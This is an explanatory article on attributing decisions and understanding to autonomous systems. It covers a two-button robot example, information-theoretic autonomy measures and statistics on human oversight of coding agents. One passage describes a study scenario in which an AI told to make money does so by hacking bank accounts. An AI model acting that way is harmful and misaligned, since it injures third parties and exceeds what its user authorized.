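# Conditions for attributing understanding and decision-making to autonomous systems

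## Autonomous systems and what is claimed about them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person directing each one. Examples include self-driving taxis, robot vacuum cleaners, camera drones that follow a hiker, and AI agents that browse the web or write code for a user. People describe these systems in words they first used for one another, saying that the car *decided* to brake or that the agent *knew* the file would disappear. A claim that a system has a goal, has made a decision or understands something is an *attribution*, and some attributions need much more evidence than others.

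Definitions of autonomy often combine separate claims. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive the environment and pursue objectives without direct outside guidance. Central to this definition is the ability to make decisions from an "evolving understanding of the environment". The definition therefore claims that the robot runs without help, that it decides, and that it understands. An engineer who is about to build all three capacities can work with this definition. It causes trouble when someone sees that nobody is steering a finished robot and assumes that the robot also decides and understands.

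### States, actions and outcomes

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The *state* is the system's situation. For a robot vacuum, that means its position in the room, the charge in its battery and the dirt on the floor. An *action* is something the system can do in that state, such as turning left, and the *outcome* is the state of the world that follows. A *policy* is the rule that determines which action the system takes in a given state. An engineer may write this rule by hand, or a training process may produce it.

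The *transition function* gives the probability that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. It describes the world, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. A *world model* is an approximation of the transition function that a system has, or that a researcher can recover from the system.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) defines the transition function as p: S × A → Δ(S) and the policy as π: S → Δ(A), where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and Δ means "a probability distribution over". The transition function takes a state and an action and returns a probability for every possible next state, while the policy takes a state and returns a probability for every possible action. The policy does not include outcomes, so a system can have an excellent policy and no information about what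 its actions lead to.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes actions as the choices an agent makes and states as its basis for making them. This is convenient shorthand, but most of it would also fit a thermostat, so it does not establish that the program chooses.

### Three claims

Someone who says that a robot "acts on its own" may mean any of the following:

- It runs without help. No person steers it or steps in while it works.
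- It decides. More than one action was open to it, and something in the system selected one of them.
- It understands what its actions bring about. It has information about outcomes, and that information makes a difference to what it does.

In the weakest sense of autonomy, *minimal autonomy*, a system only has to start or continue its own behaviour without outside direction. Watching a machine for an afternoon is usually enough to tell whether it runs without help.

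In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) sets out three requirements for choice: the chooser must act on states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternative courses of action, and those states must be the difference-making causes of what it does. He contrasts this with a sleepwalker who causes harm by accident. Although nobody guides the sleepwalker, a judge does not attribute the harm to their free will.

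Chai and Railton (2025) also treat these as separate capacities in *Agency in Humans and AI*. Their list of seven includes expectation (assigning expected values to the available behaviours), decision-making (selecting and starting a behaviour by those values "or other criteria") and autonomy (exercising the other capacities without outside control).

A household accident shows that a machine can run without help and still not understand what it is doing. NBC New York reported that Jesse Newton had scheduled his Roomba, a robot vacuum, to start at 1:30 a.m. Some time after midnight, the family dog defecated in the living room. The vacuum started on time, drove through the mess and spread it in a 25-foot trail. Newton found out after his son woke at 3 a.m. According to Gizmodo's *Creators of the Roomba Admit That It Smears Shit Around*, a spokesman for the manufacturer, iRobot, said "we see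 this a lot" and advised owners whose dogs may defecate indoors not to schedule the machine, which leaves the owner to anticipate the problem.

One such night is weak evidence that the vacuum does not understand cleaning, because a person with no sense of smell who mopped in the dark might do the same and still understand mopping. The spokesman's remark is better evidence, because the accident was common and the remedy was to keep the vacuum away from messes that it would not avoid on its own.

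It is harder to say whether the vacuum decided anything, because it did turn one way and not another when it reached the furniture. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that a smarter vacuum, one that learns a map of the room and switches itself on and off according to the dust level, has some claim to agency. They think a motion-sensitive light switch, which starts one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus, has a much weaker claim.

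Waymo's driverless taxis are an intermediate case. CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors* describes a San Francisco parking lot where idle cars honked at one another around four in the morning, as they are trained to do on the road when another car comes close. The cars detected other cars nearby and selected an action that would suit that situation on a road. The effect on people sleeping in an apartment building seems to have played no part in the selection.

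*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which users credit a program with understanding, empathy or intention because of fairly superficial cues in its language. An experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found something similar for foresight. Fifty participants read about a user who told an AI system to generate money, which the system did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the AI better able than the user to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1), more of a cause of it (80.4 against 42.2) and more to blame for it (78.4 against 45). The causal ratings are reasonable, since the AI chose the means in the story. But the foresight rating is a judgement about what went on inside the system, and the participants had read only about what it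 did.

### Autonomy and agency

*Autonomy* here means acting without a person's involvement, and *agency* means acting towards goals. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) describes agency as acting as if trying to direct the world in a particular direction.

An AI agent's autonomy and agency can vary independently. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers have it operate without its user, and agency as the capacity to act intentionally. They imagine an agent with high autonomy and low agency, whose only tool is a calculator and which runs all day in the background of an application without supervision. A second agent has many tools but often stops to ask its user for feedback, so it has more agency and less autonomy. A developer can change how often an agent asks for approval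 without changing anything else about it, which is why proposals for grading AI agents by levels of autonomy treat the level as a design decision.

The calculator example is a little off, though, because it measures agency by the number of tools a system has, which is closer to a measure of reach. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, calls reach "efficacy" and scores it separately from goal-directedness and autonomy. That approach seems better. A chess program can only move pieces on a board, yet "it is trying to capture the queen" can be the most useful description of what it is doing. Talking about goals doesn't help explain a pocket calculator in the same way, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining.

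Many writers do not separate agency from autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, explain agency as the capacity to act without external direction or control, which is nearly what Feng and colleagues mean by autonomy. The habit is old. According to *Active Inference* (2026), AI researchers inherited a definition from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings that lists both autonomy and goal-directed initiative among the properties of an agent. Their more demanding definition, which included beliefs, intentions and obligations, was not widely adopted.

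Companies also define agents differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, quote OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that stresses a language model's control over its own process and its use of tools. So when a company calls a new model "more agentic" in a press release, the company may mean that the model asks fewer questions, pursues goals more persistently, or has more tools.

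### Proxies

Researchers cannot measure goals or understanding directly, so they measure something else, called a *proxy*, and treat it as evidence.

Lassiter and Bent's survey includes a standard score for robot navigation that serves as a proxy for the ability to find a way. A test run scores 0 if the robot fails to reach its destination. Otherwise, it scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the robot took. The final score is the average over all runs. A robot that reaches its destination in 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.5 for that run. The score is a good measure of efficient arrival, but it is weaker evidence that a robot can find its way, because a cart on rails laid along the shortest route would score 1.

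### A robot with two buttons

A small example makes the gap between behaviour and its causes precise. A robot stands at a panel with two buttons. The left button delivers a battery, worth 10, with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The right button delivers a can of oil, worth 6, with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing.

The state is the robot at its panel, the actions are the two presses, and the outcomes are a battery, a can of oil or nothing. A button's average payoff is the probability of a delivery times the value of the item delivered, which is 0.8 × 10 = 8 for the left button and 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the right.

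Now suppose that any one of four machines may be operating the robot.

| Machine | What it contains | Why it presses left |
|---|---|---|
| Jammed machine | A mechanism stuck on the left button | It can make no other movement |
| Table machine | A fixed table that pairs this state with "left" | The table has no other entry for this state |
| Habit machine | One learned value per button, about 8 and about 3 | 8 is larger than 3 |
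| Planning machine | The probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and separately the worths 10 and 6 | 0.8 × 10 is larger than 0.5 × 6 |

The habit machine got its stored values by practice. After each press, it moved that button's value a tenth of the way towards the payoff it had just received. Starting from 0, a battery takes the left button's value to 1, a second battery takes it to 1.9, and an empty delivery brings it back down to 1.71. After many presses, the value hovers around 8. The right button's value reaches around 3 in the same way.

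The number the habit machine stores contains no information about batteries. An 8 could come from a prize worth 10 that arrives four times in five, a prize worth 8 that always arrives, or a prize worth 20 that arrives two times in five, and the stored number is the same in all three cases. The planning machine stores the prize's worth and its probability separately and multiplies them when needed.

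Dung, like many psychologists, calls the habit machine's method *habitual control*. The system picks an action by the value it has stored for that action, without representing the outcome. The planning machine's method is *goal-directed control*. The system predicts the outcome of each action and weighs that prediction by the outcome's current value.

In ordinary operation, all four machines press left every time, and each collects a battery on about 80% of its presses. In the notation above, they have the same policy, since each presses left with probability 1, so we could not tell them apart even from a longer log of their presses.

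All four machines run without help, but which of them decide depends on the account of deciding one adopts. The jammed machine does not decide under any account that requires alternatives. The table machine has an alternative, because its right button works, but if anyone compared the two buttons, it was the person who wrote the table. The habit machine does compare them, and it easily meets Chai and Railton's description of decision-making. Their phrase "or other criteria" might make the description broad enough to cover the table machine too. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) finds that naturalistic accounts of free will and responsibility converge on a stricter standard: representing possible courses of action, assessing their consequences and selecting accordingly. Of the four machines, only the planning machine meets this standard.

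A sceptic would reject all four. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation and a moment of conscious decision. It objects that AI systems get their aims from outside and behave deterministically, apart from any randomness their developers build in. Somebody did give the planning machine its 10 and its 6. But determinism applies equally to a jammed lever and to a machine that compares predictions, so it cannot distinguish them, and List points out that human beings also consist of mindless parts. The paper also claims that an internal representation is "not present at all", which is false of the planning machine, which was built to have one, and would have to be checked for any real system.

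The planning machine is the only candidate for understanding, and the case for it is weak. It represents a battery as a label with a probability and a value attached, but does not represent what batteries are for.

### What could justify an attribution

Philosophers give three kinds of answer to the question of when it is justified to attribute understanding or decision-making to a system. The first is that the attribution is justified when it helps predict what the system will do, an approach Daniel Dennett named the intentional stance. The second is that the right internal states must cause the behaviour, which most defenders of the standard theory of action assume, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*. The third and most demanding is that the system must be able to reflect on its own reasons or motives, or must have conscious experience.

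*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sorts theories of belief and desire along similar lines, and the verdict on the robot depends on which theory is chosen. "It is after batteries" predicts all four logs perfectly, so under the test of prediction, ordinary running gives no reason to treat the table machine and the planning machine differently. The jammed machine would pass this test too, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that Dennett also requires talk of beliefs and desires to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object does. The jammed machine fails that condition because "it is stuck" explains it completely. A test of internal causes separates the planning machine from the others, provided that somebody can look inside. A requirement of reflection rules out all four machines because none of them represents its own reasons, and a requirement of experience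 would almost certainly rule them out too.

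## Minimal autonomy and how information theory measures it

Writers disagree widely about how little a system needs in order to count as minimally autonomous. Their definitions range from one that includes a wall clock to one that excludes nearly every robot. In *Autonomy: What is it?*, Boden (2008) calls autonomy a buzz-word in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in simulations, robots and chemicals. She was introducing a journal issue meant to clarify the concept, and she warned readers not to expect the clarifications to be consistent with one another.

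### Where to set the minimum

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives three criteria for an agent. It must be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). By these criteria, a wall clock is only autonomous and a doorbell is only interactive. The criteria don't refer to mental states because Floridi and Sanders wanted to discuss what artificial agents do without first settling whether they have minds.

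The criteria apply only at a *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features that an observer has chosen to describe. The habit machine from the two-button example shows why this choice matters. An observer who records only its presses and payoffs sees a machine that can change its rule, because after enough empty deliveries from the left button it would start pressing the right one. An observer who also records the two stored values sees a single fixed formula for updating them, so the machine is adaptable only at the first level. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, draws a similar distinction between the user's view and the designer's. It argues that a designer who can see an unmodifiable table controlling an agent can tell that agent apart from a human one, and bears full responsibility for the agent's actions.

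Dung distinguishes two levels of autonomy. At the lower level, a system only has to initiate its own behaviour. A television doesn't qualify because it does nothing until somebody switches it on, and Dung says ChatGPT doesn't either because it waits for a prompt. Animals and computer-controlled videogame characters do qualify. The higher level also requires learning. Dung argues that if most of a system's dispositions came from its designer, the designer still controls much of its behaviour. He allows for some innate knowledge, and his example of high autonomy is the cat, which acquires new preferences over its lifetime.

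The lower level is easier to reach than it looks. If a developer attaches a timer that sends a language model a prompt every hour, the combined system starts itself, although the model has not changed. The Roomba that ran into the dog's mess also started itself on a timer.

The higher level of autonomy ranks the button-pressing machines oddly. The habit machine has a better claim to it than the planning machine because only the habit machine learned its values, yet the habit machine represents nothing about outcomes.

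The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela required much more. They described living things as *autopoietic*, or self-producing, because the processes in a cell make the components that carry out those processes, including the membrane that holds them together. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (Aguilera and Di Paolo, 2018) describes autonomous systems in this tradition as preserving themselves against internal and external disturbances, within boundaries that they define and maintain. The enactivist view of agency grew out of the same work. A robot vacuum preserves itself to a small degree when it drives back to its charger, but it relies on a factory to make its shell and on its owner to replace its brushes.

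Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) also start from autopoiesis in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*. But they distinguish constitutive autonomy, which is biological, from interactive autonomy, which is cognitive, as Albantakis (2021) reports in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*. Robots and programs are candidates only for interactive autonomy.

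### Measuring self-determination in bits

Companies that deploy AI agents tend to use run time or permissions as proxies for autonomy. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: An Information Theoretic Perspective*, wanted a measure that would apply to any system with states, and were surprised that so few had been proposed. Roughly, they consider a system autonomous to the extent that its own present state determines its next state.

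The measure needs two ideas from information theory. The *entropy* of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely states have 2 bits, and something that never changes has 0. *Mutual information* is the amount of uncertainty about X that disappears when an observer learns Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

If a lamp is on half the time and the wall switch fully controls it, looking at the switch removes all the uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If a loose wire makes the lamp match the switch only three times in four, about 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.19 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), measures how much learning Y reduces uncertainty about X for an observer who already knows Z.

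Now let S be the system's state, E the state of its environment and S' the system's next state. The two measures are:

A* = I(S';S)

A = I(S';S|E)

A* is how much the system's present state reveals about its next one. A is how much it reveals to someone who already knows the state of the environment. (Bertschinger and colleagues condition on the environment's history. One step is enough for the examples below.)

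A simple identity connects the two. Suppose an observer wants to predict S' and will learn both S and E. The total information available is I(S';S,E) = H(S') − H(S'|S,E). If the observer learns S first, the total splits like this:

I(S';S,E) = [H(S') − H(S'|S)] + [H(S'|S) − H(S'|S,E)] = I(S';S) + I(S';E|S)

If the observer learns E first, it splits like this:

I(S';S,E) = [H(S') − H(S'|E)] + [H(S'|E) − H(S'|S,E)] = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E)

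Both lines have the same total, so

A* + I(S';E|S) = A + I(S';E).

The order in which we learn S and E doesn't change the total, but it changes how the total is split. S and E often carry some of the same information about S'. A* attributes this overlap to the system, and A attributes it to the environment. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) uses this identity to look for individuals in biological data. It calls the term I(S';E|S), the new information that flows in from the environment, *non-closure*. When non-closure is zero, the system is *informationally closed*, which means that its own state already predicts any influence the environment has on it.

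In a working paper on the same proposal, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the system cannot influence its environment and A* when it fully controls it. A robot that stacks boxes shows why. The positions of the boxes are part of the environment, but the robot put them there, so conditioning on them subtracts some of the robot's own contribution. Most robots influence their surroundings without fully controlling them, so neither measure is quite right for them.

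### A counter, a copier and a push-button light

Three small devices show how the measures behave.

The first example is an isolated counter that steps through four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and then repeats. An observer who checks it at a random moment is equally likely to find it in any of the four, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the present state removes all of this uncertainty. The environment does not affect the counter, so knowing the environment makes no difference, and A and A* are both 2 bits.

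At each step, the second device's environment produces a new random bit, and the device copies that bit as its next state. Its present state is a copy of an earlier bit, which is independent of the new one, so both measures are 0.

The third device's next state is the *exclusive-or* of its current state and a random environmental bit, so it is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. A push-button light works this way, since it changes when someone presses the button and otherwise stays as it was. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a press at each step. An observer who knows only whether the light is on cannot predict its next state, so A* is 0. Knowing only whether the button is pressed doesn't help either. But an observer who knows whether the button is pressed and then learns whether the light is on can predict the next state with certainty, so A is 1 bit. Krakauer and colleagues call cases where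 A is larger than A* complementary or synergistic.

| Device | A* | I(S';E\|S) | A | I(S';E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated counter | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Copier | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Push-button light | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In each row, the first two numbers and the last two have the same sum, as the identity requires.

The counter scores highest on both measures, yet it is the only one of the three devices whose behavior doesn't depend on its surroundings. Part of its lead comes from having four states when the others have two. But a two-state counter, such as a blinking light, would still score 1 bit on both measures, the same as the push-button light on A and more than it on A*. A digital clock that shows hours, minutes and seconds has 86,400 states and an A* of about 16.4 bits. The mathematics is correct, since a clock does determine its own next state, and anyone who means only that by "autonomous"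 should accept the result. The scores don't measure how well a system copes with its surroundings, though.

The four button-pressing machines score even lower. They always press left, so there is no uncertainty about the next press to remove, and they all score 0 when only their presses are measured. Including their internal states raises only the habit machine's score, because its stored value changes with each payoff. The planning machine's internal numbers stay the same during ordinary running, so it still scores 0, the same as the jammed machine.

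Correlation also causes a problem. If a second counter in the environment starts at the same moment as the first, the first counter's A drops from 2 bits to 0, even though neither counter affects the other. This is because an observer who can see the second counter learns nothing more from the first. A* remains 2 bits.

### What the scores pick up in evolved agents

Albantakis tested these measures and many others on artificial agents that had evolved in a computer simulation. Each agent was a network with at most four internal units between its sensors and its motors, and it had to follow a path marked with symbols for left and right turns. In the easy version, the symbols always meant the same thing. In two harder versions, their meaning changed at random from trial to trial, so an agent did best if it worked out the current meaning and remembered it. She ran the evolution 50 times for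 each version, took one agent from each run, and compared the 97 that could complete every path.

A, conditioned on the last four sensor readings, was close to 0 in the easy version of the task and about 1 bit in the harder ones. Albantakis thinks this bit is probably the remembered meaning of the symbols. Bertschinger (2009) had also found that measured autonomy was closely related to memory. Within each version, A hardly varied even though the networks were wired quite differently, so the score seems to have depended more on the demands of the task than on the individual agent.

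A causal version of A gave different results. To calculate it, Albantakis set an agent's network to every possible state and worked out what followed, rather than observing which states came up while the agent was running. These scores varied a good deal between agents on the same task. She concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. That seems right, so a log of behaviour isn't enough to measure autonomy in this sense.

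Her results also raise the question of whether memory should count. The agents had learned the code from their environment, so the 1 bit might disappear if the observer had a longer record of their sensor inputs. Similarly, someone who knows that the push-button light was off on its first day and has a complete list of the presses since then can work out its present state without looking, so A is 0 relative to that list. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history, A may capture only the random noise inside a system. She thinks memory should count to some extent because it frees a system from its immediate surroundings. For example, a cat that burned its paw on a stove last winter learned from its environment to avoid the stove, but it does so even when the stove is cold.

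### Information that a system needs to survive

The counter has no use for information about the world. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) proposes a measure that depends on such a use. It defines *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. To test for it, one scrambles the information the system shares with its environment and checks whether the system survives less well.

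They give the example of birds that hide food in a forest and remember where. If the birds were moved to random places, their memories would no longer match their surroundings, and more of them would die over the following year. Rocks swapped between fields would crumble no faster. A hurricane depends on a constant supply of energy from warm water, but if it were moved to another stretch of warm ocean, it would be in much the same condition an hour later. So the birds have a lot of semantic information, and rocks and hurricanes have very little.

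Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure how well a system is surviving, which they call its *viability*, by the negative of the entropy of its state. They do this because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms would be a living bacterium, so a system whose state could be almost anything is probably dead. The value of the shared information is the difference between the system's viability with that information intact and its viability with it scrambled.

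Not all the information an agent shares with its environment matters, so measuring the part that does also involves finding the heaviest scrambling of that information that does the agent no harm. In one worked example, food lies in one of five places in a row, with equal probability, and an agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is. That knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it doesn't matter whether the food is in place 2, 3 or 4. Merging those three places leaves three possibilities, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Their entropy is about 1.37 bits, and only this part of the agent's knowledge is semantic information. In a variant where the agent moves away from the food, the value of the information is negative.

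The measure also applies to information that a system acquires over time, as when a bacterium senses the direction of food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble this flow of information, I(S';E|S), at each step. Krakauer and colleagues call the same term non-closure because an inflow from the environment makes a system less closed, but in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account that inflow can keep the system alive.

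This corrects the ranking, in a way. An isolated counter shares no information with its environment, so its semantic information is 0. The copier and the push-button light take in a bit at every step, but scrambling that bit leaves them no worse off, so they also score 0. This is an improvement because information counts only if it makes a causal difference to how things go for the system. The measure can also register a mistake, which neither A nor A* can do, because information can harm the system.

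The measure fits organisms better than it fits machines. Suppose a robot vacuum has information about where its charger and the dirt are. The information about the charger helps it survive if viability means having a charged battery, but hardly matters if viability means keeping its parts in order, because a flat battery leaves the parts intact. The information about the dirt makes little difference to survival under either definition, even though the vacuum's purpose is to clean. The measure fits a guided missile even less well, because the missile uses information about its target to destroy itself.

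A researcher could choose a different viability function, such as success at cleaning, but then the goal would come from outside the system, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid. They admit that the scientist chooses the viability function in their framework too. They defend choosing survival on the grounds that it is defined for any physical system, and that an agent with almost any long-running goal has to keep existing to achieve it. This is a fair reason to treat survival as a default for animals, but it is less convincing for a machine that people repair, restart and replace.

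Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example of an artificial pancreas, which measures a person's blood glucose and delivers insulin, suggests a better way to apply their measure to machines. They treat the person as the system and the device as part of the environment, and ask how much the device's observations contribute to the person's survival. The information is in the device, but it is meaningful for the patient. Many useful machines are like this, and for them a large score shows that someone depends on the machine, not that the machine is autonomous.

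### Where the system ends

All of these measures require someone to first divide the world into a system and an environment, and it isn't always obvious how to do that. For example, a virus cannot reproduce without the machinery of a host cell. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that the virus might be one small part of a larger individual that includes much of the cell.

Choosing the boundary that gives the highest autonomy score doesn't work. Krakauer and colleagues prove that A and A* never fall when the system gets bigger, so this rule would favor including everything. Two unrelated four-state counters, for example, score 4 bits when treated as one system. Krakauer and colleagues therefore propose measuring non-closure as well, and extending the boundary when autonomy rises and non-closure falls. This keeps the counters separate, because each was already closed. It would join the copier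 to the source of its random bits, because A* would rise from 0 to 1 bit and non-closure would fall from 1 bit to 0. Some people will find that sensible, while others will object that it only adds the copier's environment to the system.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, identifies an entity before asking about its actions. He works with simple simulated worlds like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Ay and colleagues had tried their own measure on gliders, which are patterns that travel across this grid. When two gliders collide and one comes out, a method that examines each moment separately cannot determine whether that glider is one of the original two. Biehl therefore evaluates whole stretches of space and time, and counts a pattern as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. He notes that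 soap bubbles also meet this condition, so an entity need not be an agent.

Aguilera and Di Paolo object to drawing boundaries from correlations, because correlations do not show whether the system or the environment produced them. They instead cut connections inside a simulated system, replace the missing signals with noise, and measure how much the system's future changes. This separated an agent from its surroundings in simple cases. Other approaches are far more permissive, such as the free energy principle, which treats a system as anything that appears to make inferences about its environment. Baltieri, Iizuka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hybrid Life* that almost everything might then count as a system unless someone adds further constraints. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary and timescale that give the most semantic information, but leave this for future work.

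The choice of boundary between an AI agent and its environment can determine its autonomy score, A, even though the program does the same thing either way. A language model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one call to the next. At each step it receives a transcript of the work so far and adds to it. If the transcript counts as part of the environment, an observer who has read it learns nothing more about the model's next output from its previous one, so A is 0, as it was for the copier. If the transcript counts as part of the system, the system carries its past with it, and A can be very large.

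## Measures of autonomy in deployed AI agents

An AI agent leaves a record of when it started, which tools it used and when a person stepped in. Companies and evaluators usually measure an agent's autonomy by counting things in that record or grading the settings it runs under, rather than by computing an information measure such as A. The resulting numbers are all called autonomy, but one can depend on a checkbox in the product's settings and another on how long the same job would take a person.

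### Level scales

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role its user plays. At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans and does the work while the agent helps on request. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant, who gives feedback and direction but may have no way to take control. At level 4, the user is an approver, and at level 5, an observer.

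The paper illustrates the scale with an imaginary agent whose model, tools and task stay the same at every level. The task is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user opens the browser and decides what to read, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, keeping the data analysis and leaving the reading to the agent. At level 3, the agent plans the whole review and checks its references with the user as it works.

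This scale uses a product's design to measure how much autonomy an agent is permitted. The measure can help someone decide how closely to supervise an agent, and Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could use it to issue "autonomy certificates". The level doesn't indicate ability, since a weak agent can run at level 5 if its task is simple enough. It doesn't always indicate human involvement either, because the "user" may be another AI. A coding agent that consults a second AI at every step has a low level even if no person is checking on either of them.

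In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy from A.0 to A.5, adapting the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars. A system at A.0 can act only as its principal, the person or system it acts for, dictates. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as a capacity, so an agent that could work alone but has orders to ask first might rank high on their scale and low on Feng and colleagues'. They also grade efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately, which gives each system a profile instead of a single rank.

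Levels of autonomy designed for cars are harder to apply to AI agents. Driving is one task, so it is usually clear who is doing it. An AI agent may have different permissions for different tasks, such as booking a table and rewriting a database, in which case a single level for the whole agent is not very informative.

### Time worked without interruption

Level scales describe how a designer intends an agent to run. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people actually run agents, using millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but people use that product overwhelmingly for software. Data from the public API, which customers use to connect Claude to their own programs, covered thousands of customers, but the researchers could examine only single *tool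 calls* there, such as running a command or sending a message.

Each turn in Claude Code was timed from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed roughly the same, so the near-doubling applies only to the longest turns.

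The length of the longest turns rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out, and Anthropic took this as a sign that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because a jump in ability would also look smooth if users switched to a new model over several weeks. The longest turns also got somewhat shorter after mid-January, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to a doubling of the user base and to people returning from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If that explanation is right, changes in who was using the product could also have contributed to the earlier rise.

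Turn length measures how long an agent works before stopping, and Anthropic calls it an imperfect proxy for autonomy. One reason is that it depends on how fast the model generates output. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would take 18 minutes in that mode, though the agent would do the same work with no more supervision. Splitting a job among several subagents also shortens the turn.

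Stopping to ask a question also shortens a turn, so an agent that misreads its instructions and carries on will have a longer turn than one that asks for clarification. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops were to request missing passwords, access or the like. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic describes this as Claude limiting its own autonomy, but concedes in a footnote that stopping to ask is in a sense a form of agency.

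### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned this off completely in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. This *auto-approval* rate directly measures permission. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise may come from users eventually changing a setting they never liked, rather than from growing trust.

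The same users interrupted Claude more as they gained experience, from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check every action before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt later, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Counting each interruption as a loss of autonomy would imply that experienced users allow their agents less of it, which contradicts the approval figures.

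That is probably part of it, but longer turns alone could produce a similar rise. A user with a 5% chance of interrupting in any given minute will interrupt 5% of one-minute turns and nearly 10% of two-minute turns (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). If experienced users' turns run about twice as long, those users could interrupt more turns without watching more closely. Harder tasks would have a similar effect, as Anthropic notes.

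The reasons for interrupting also matter. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone, which doesn't count against the agent.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So people may intervene either more or less often as they become more willing to let the agent work, and an intervention rate is hard to interpret without knowing the agent's permissions.

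### Autonomy scores given by a model

For the public API, Anthropic had Claude read 998,481 tool calls in context and score each from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A high autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be operating independently rather than following explicit human instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
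|---|---|---|
| Routine health checks on computer systems | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |

A routine health check, which a program runs at intervals to see whether a system is still working, scored 8.0, far above repairing a live application. The score depends on how independent the agent is of instruction, and nobody asks for each check. A wall clock counts as autonomous by Floridi and Sanders's criteria for much the same reason. The score does not reflect the choices a task involves, although a repair usually involves more of them than a health check. Making a restaurant reservation also falls near the bottom, at 3 to 4, even though the agent may have to choose among several restaurants and times.

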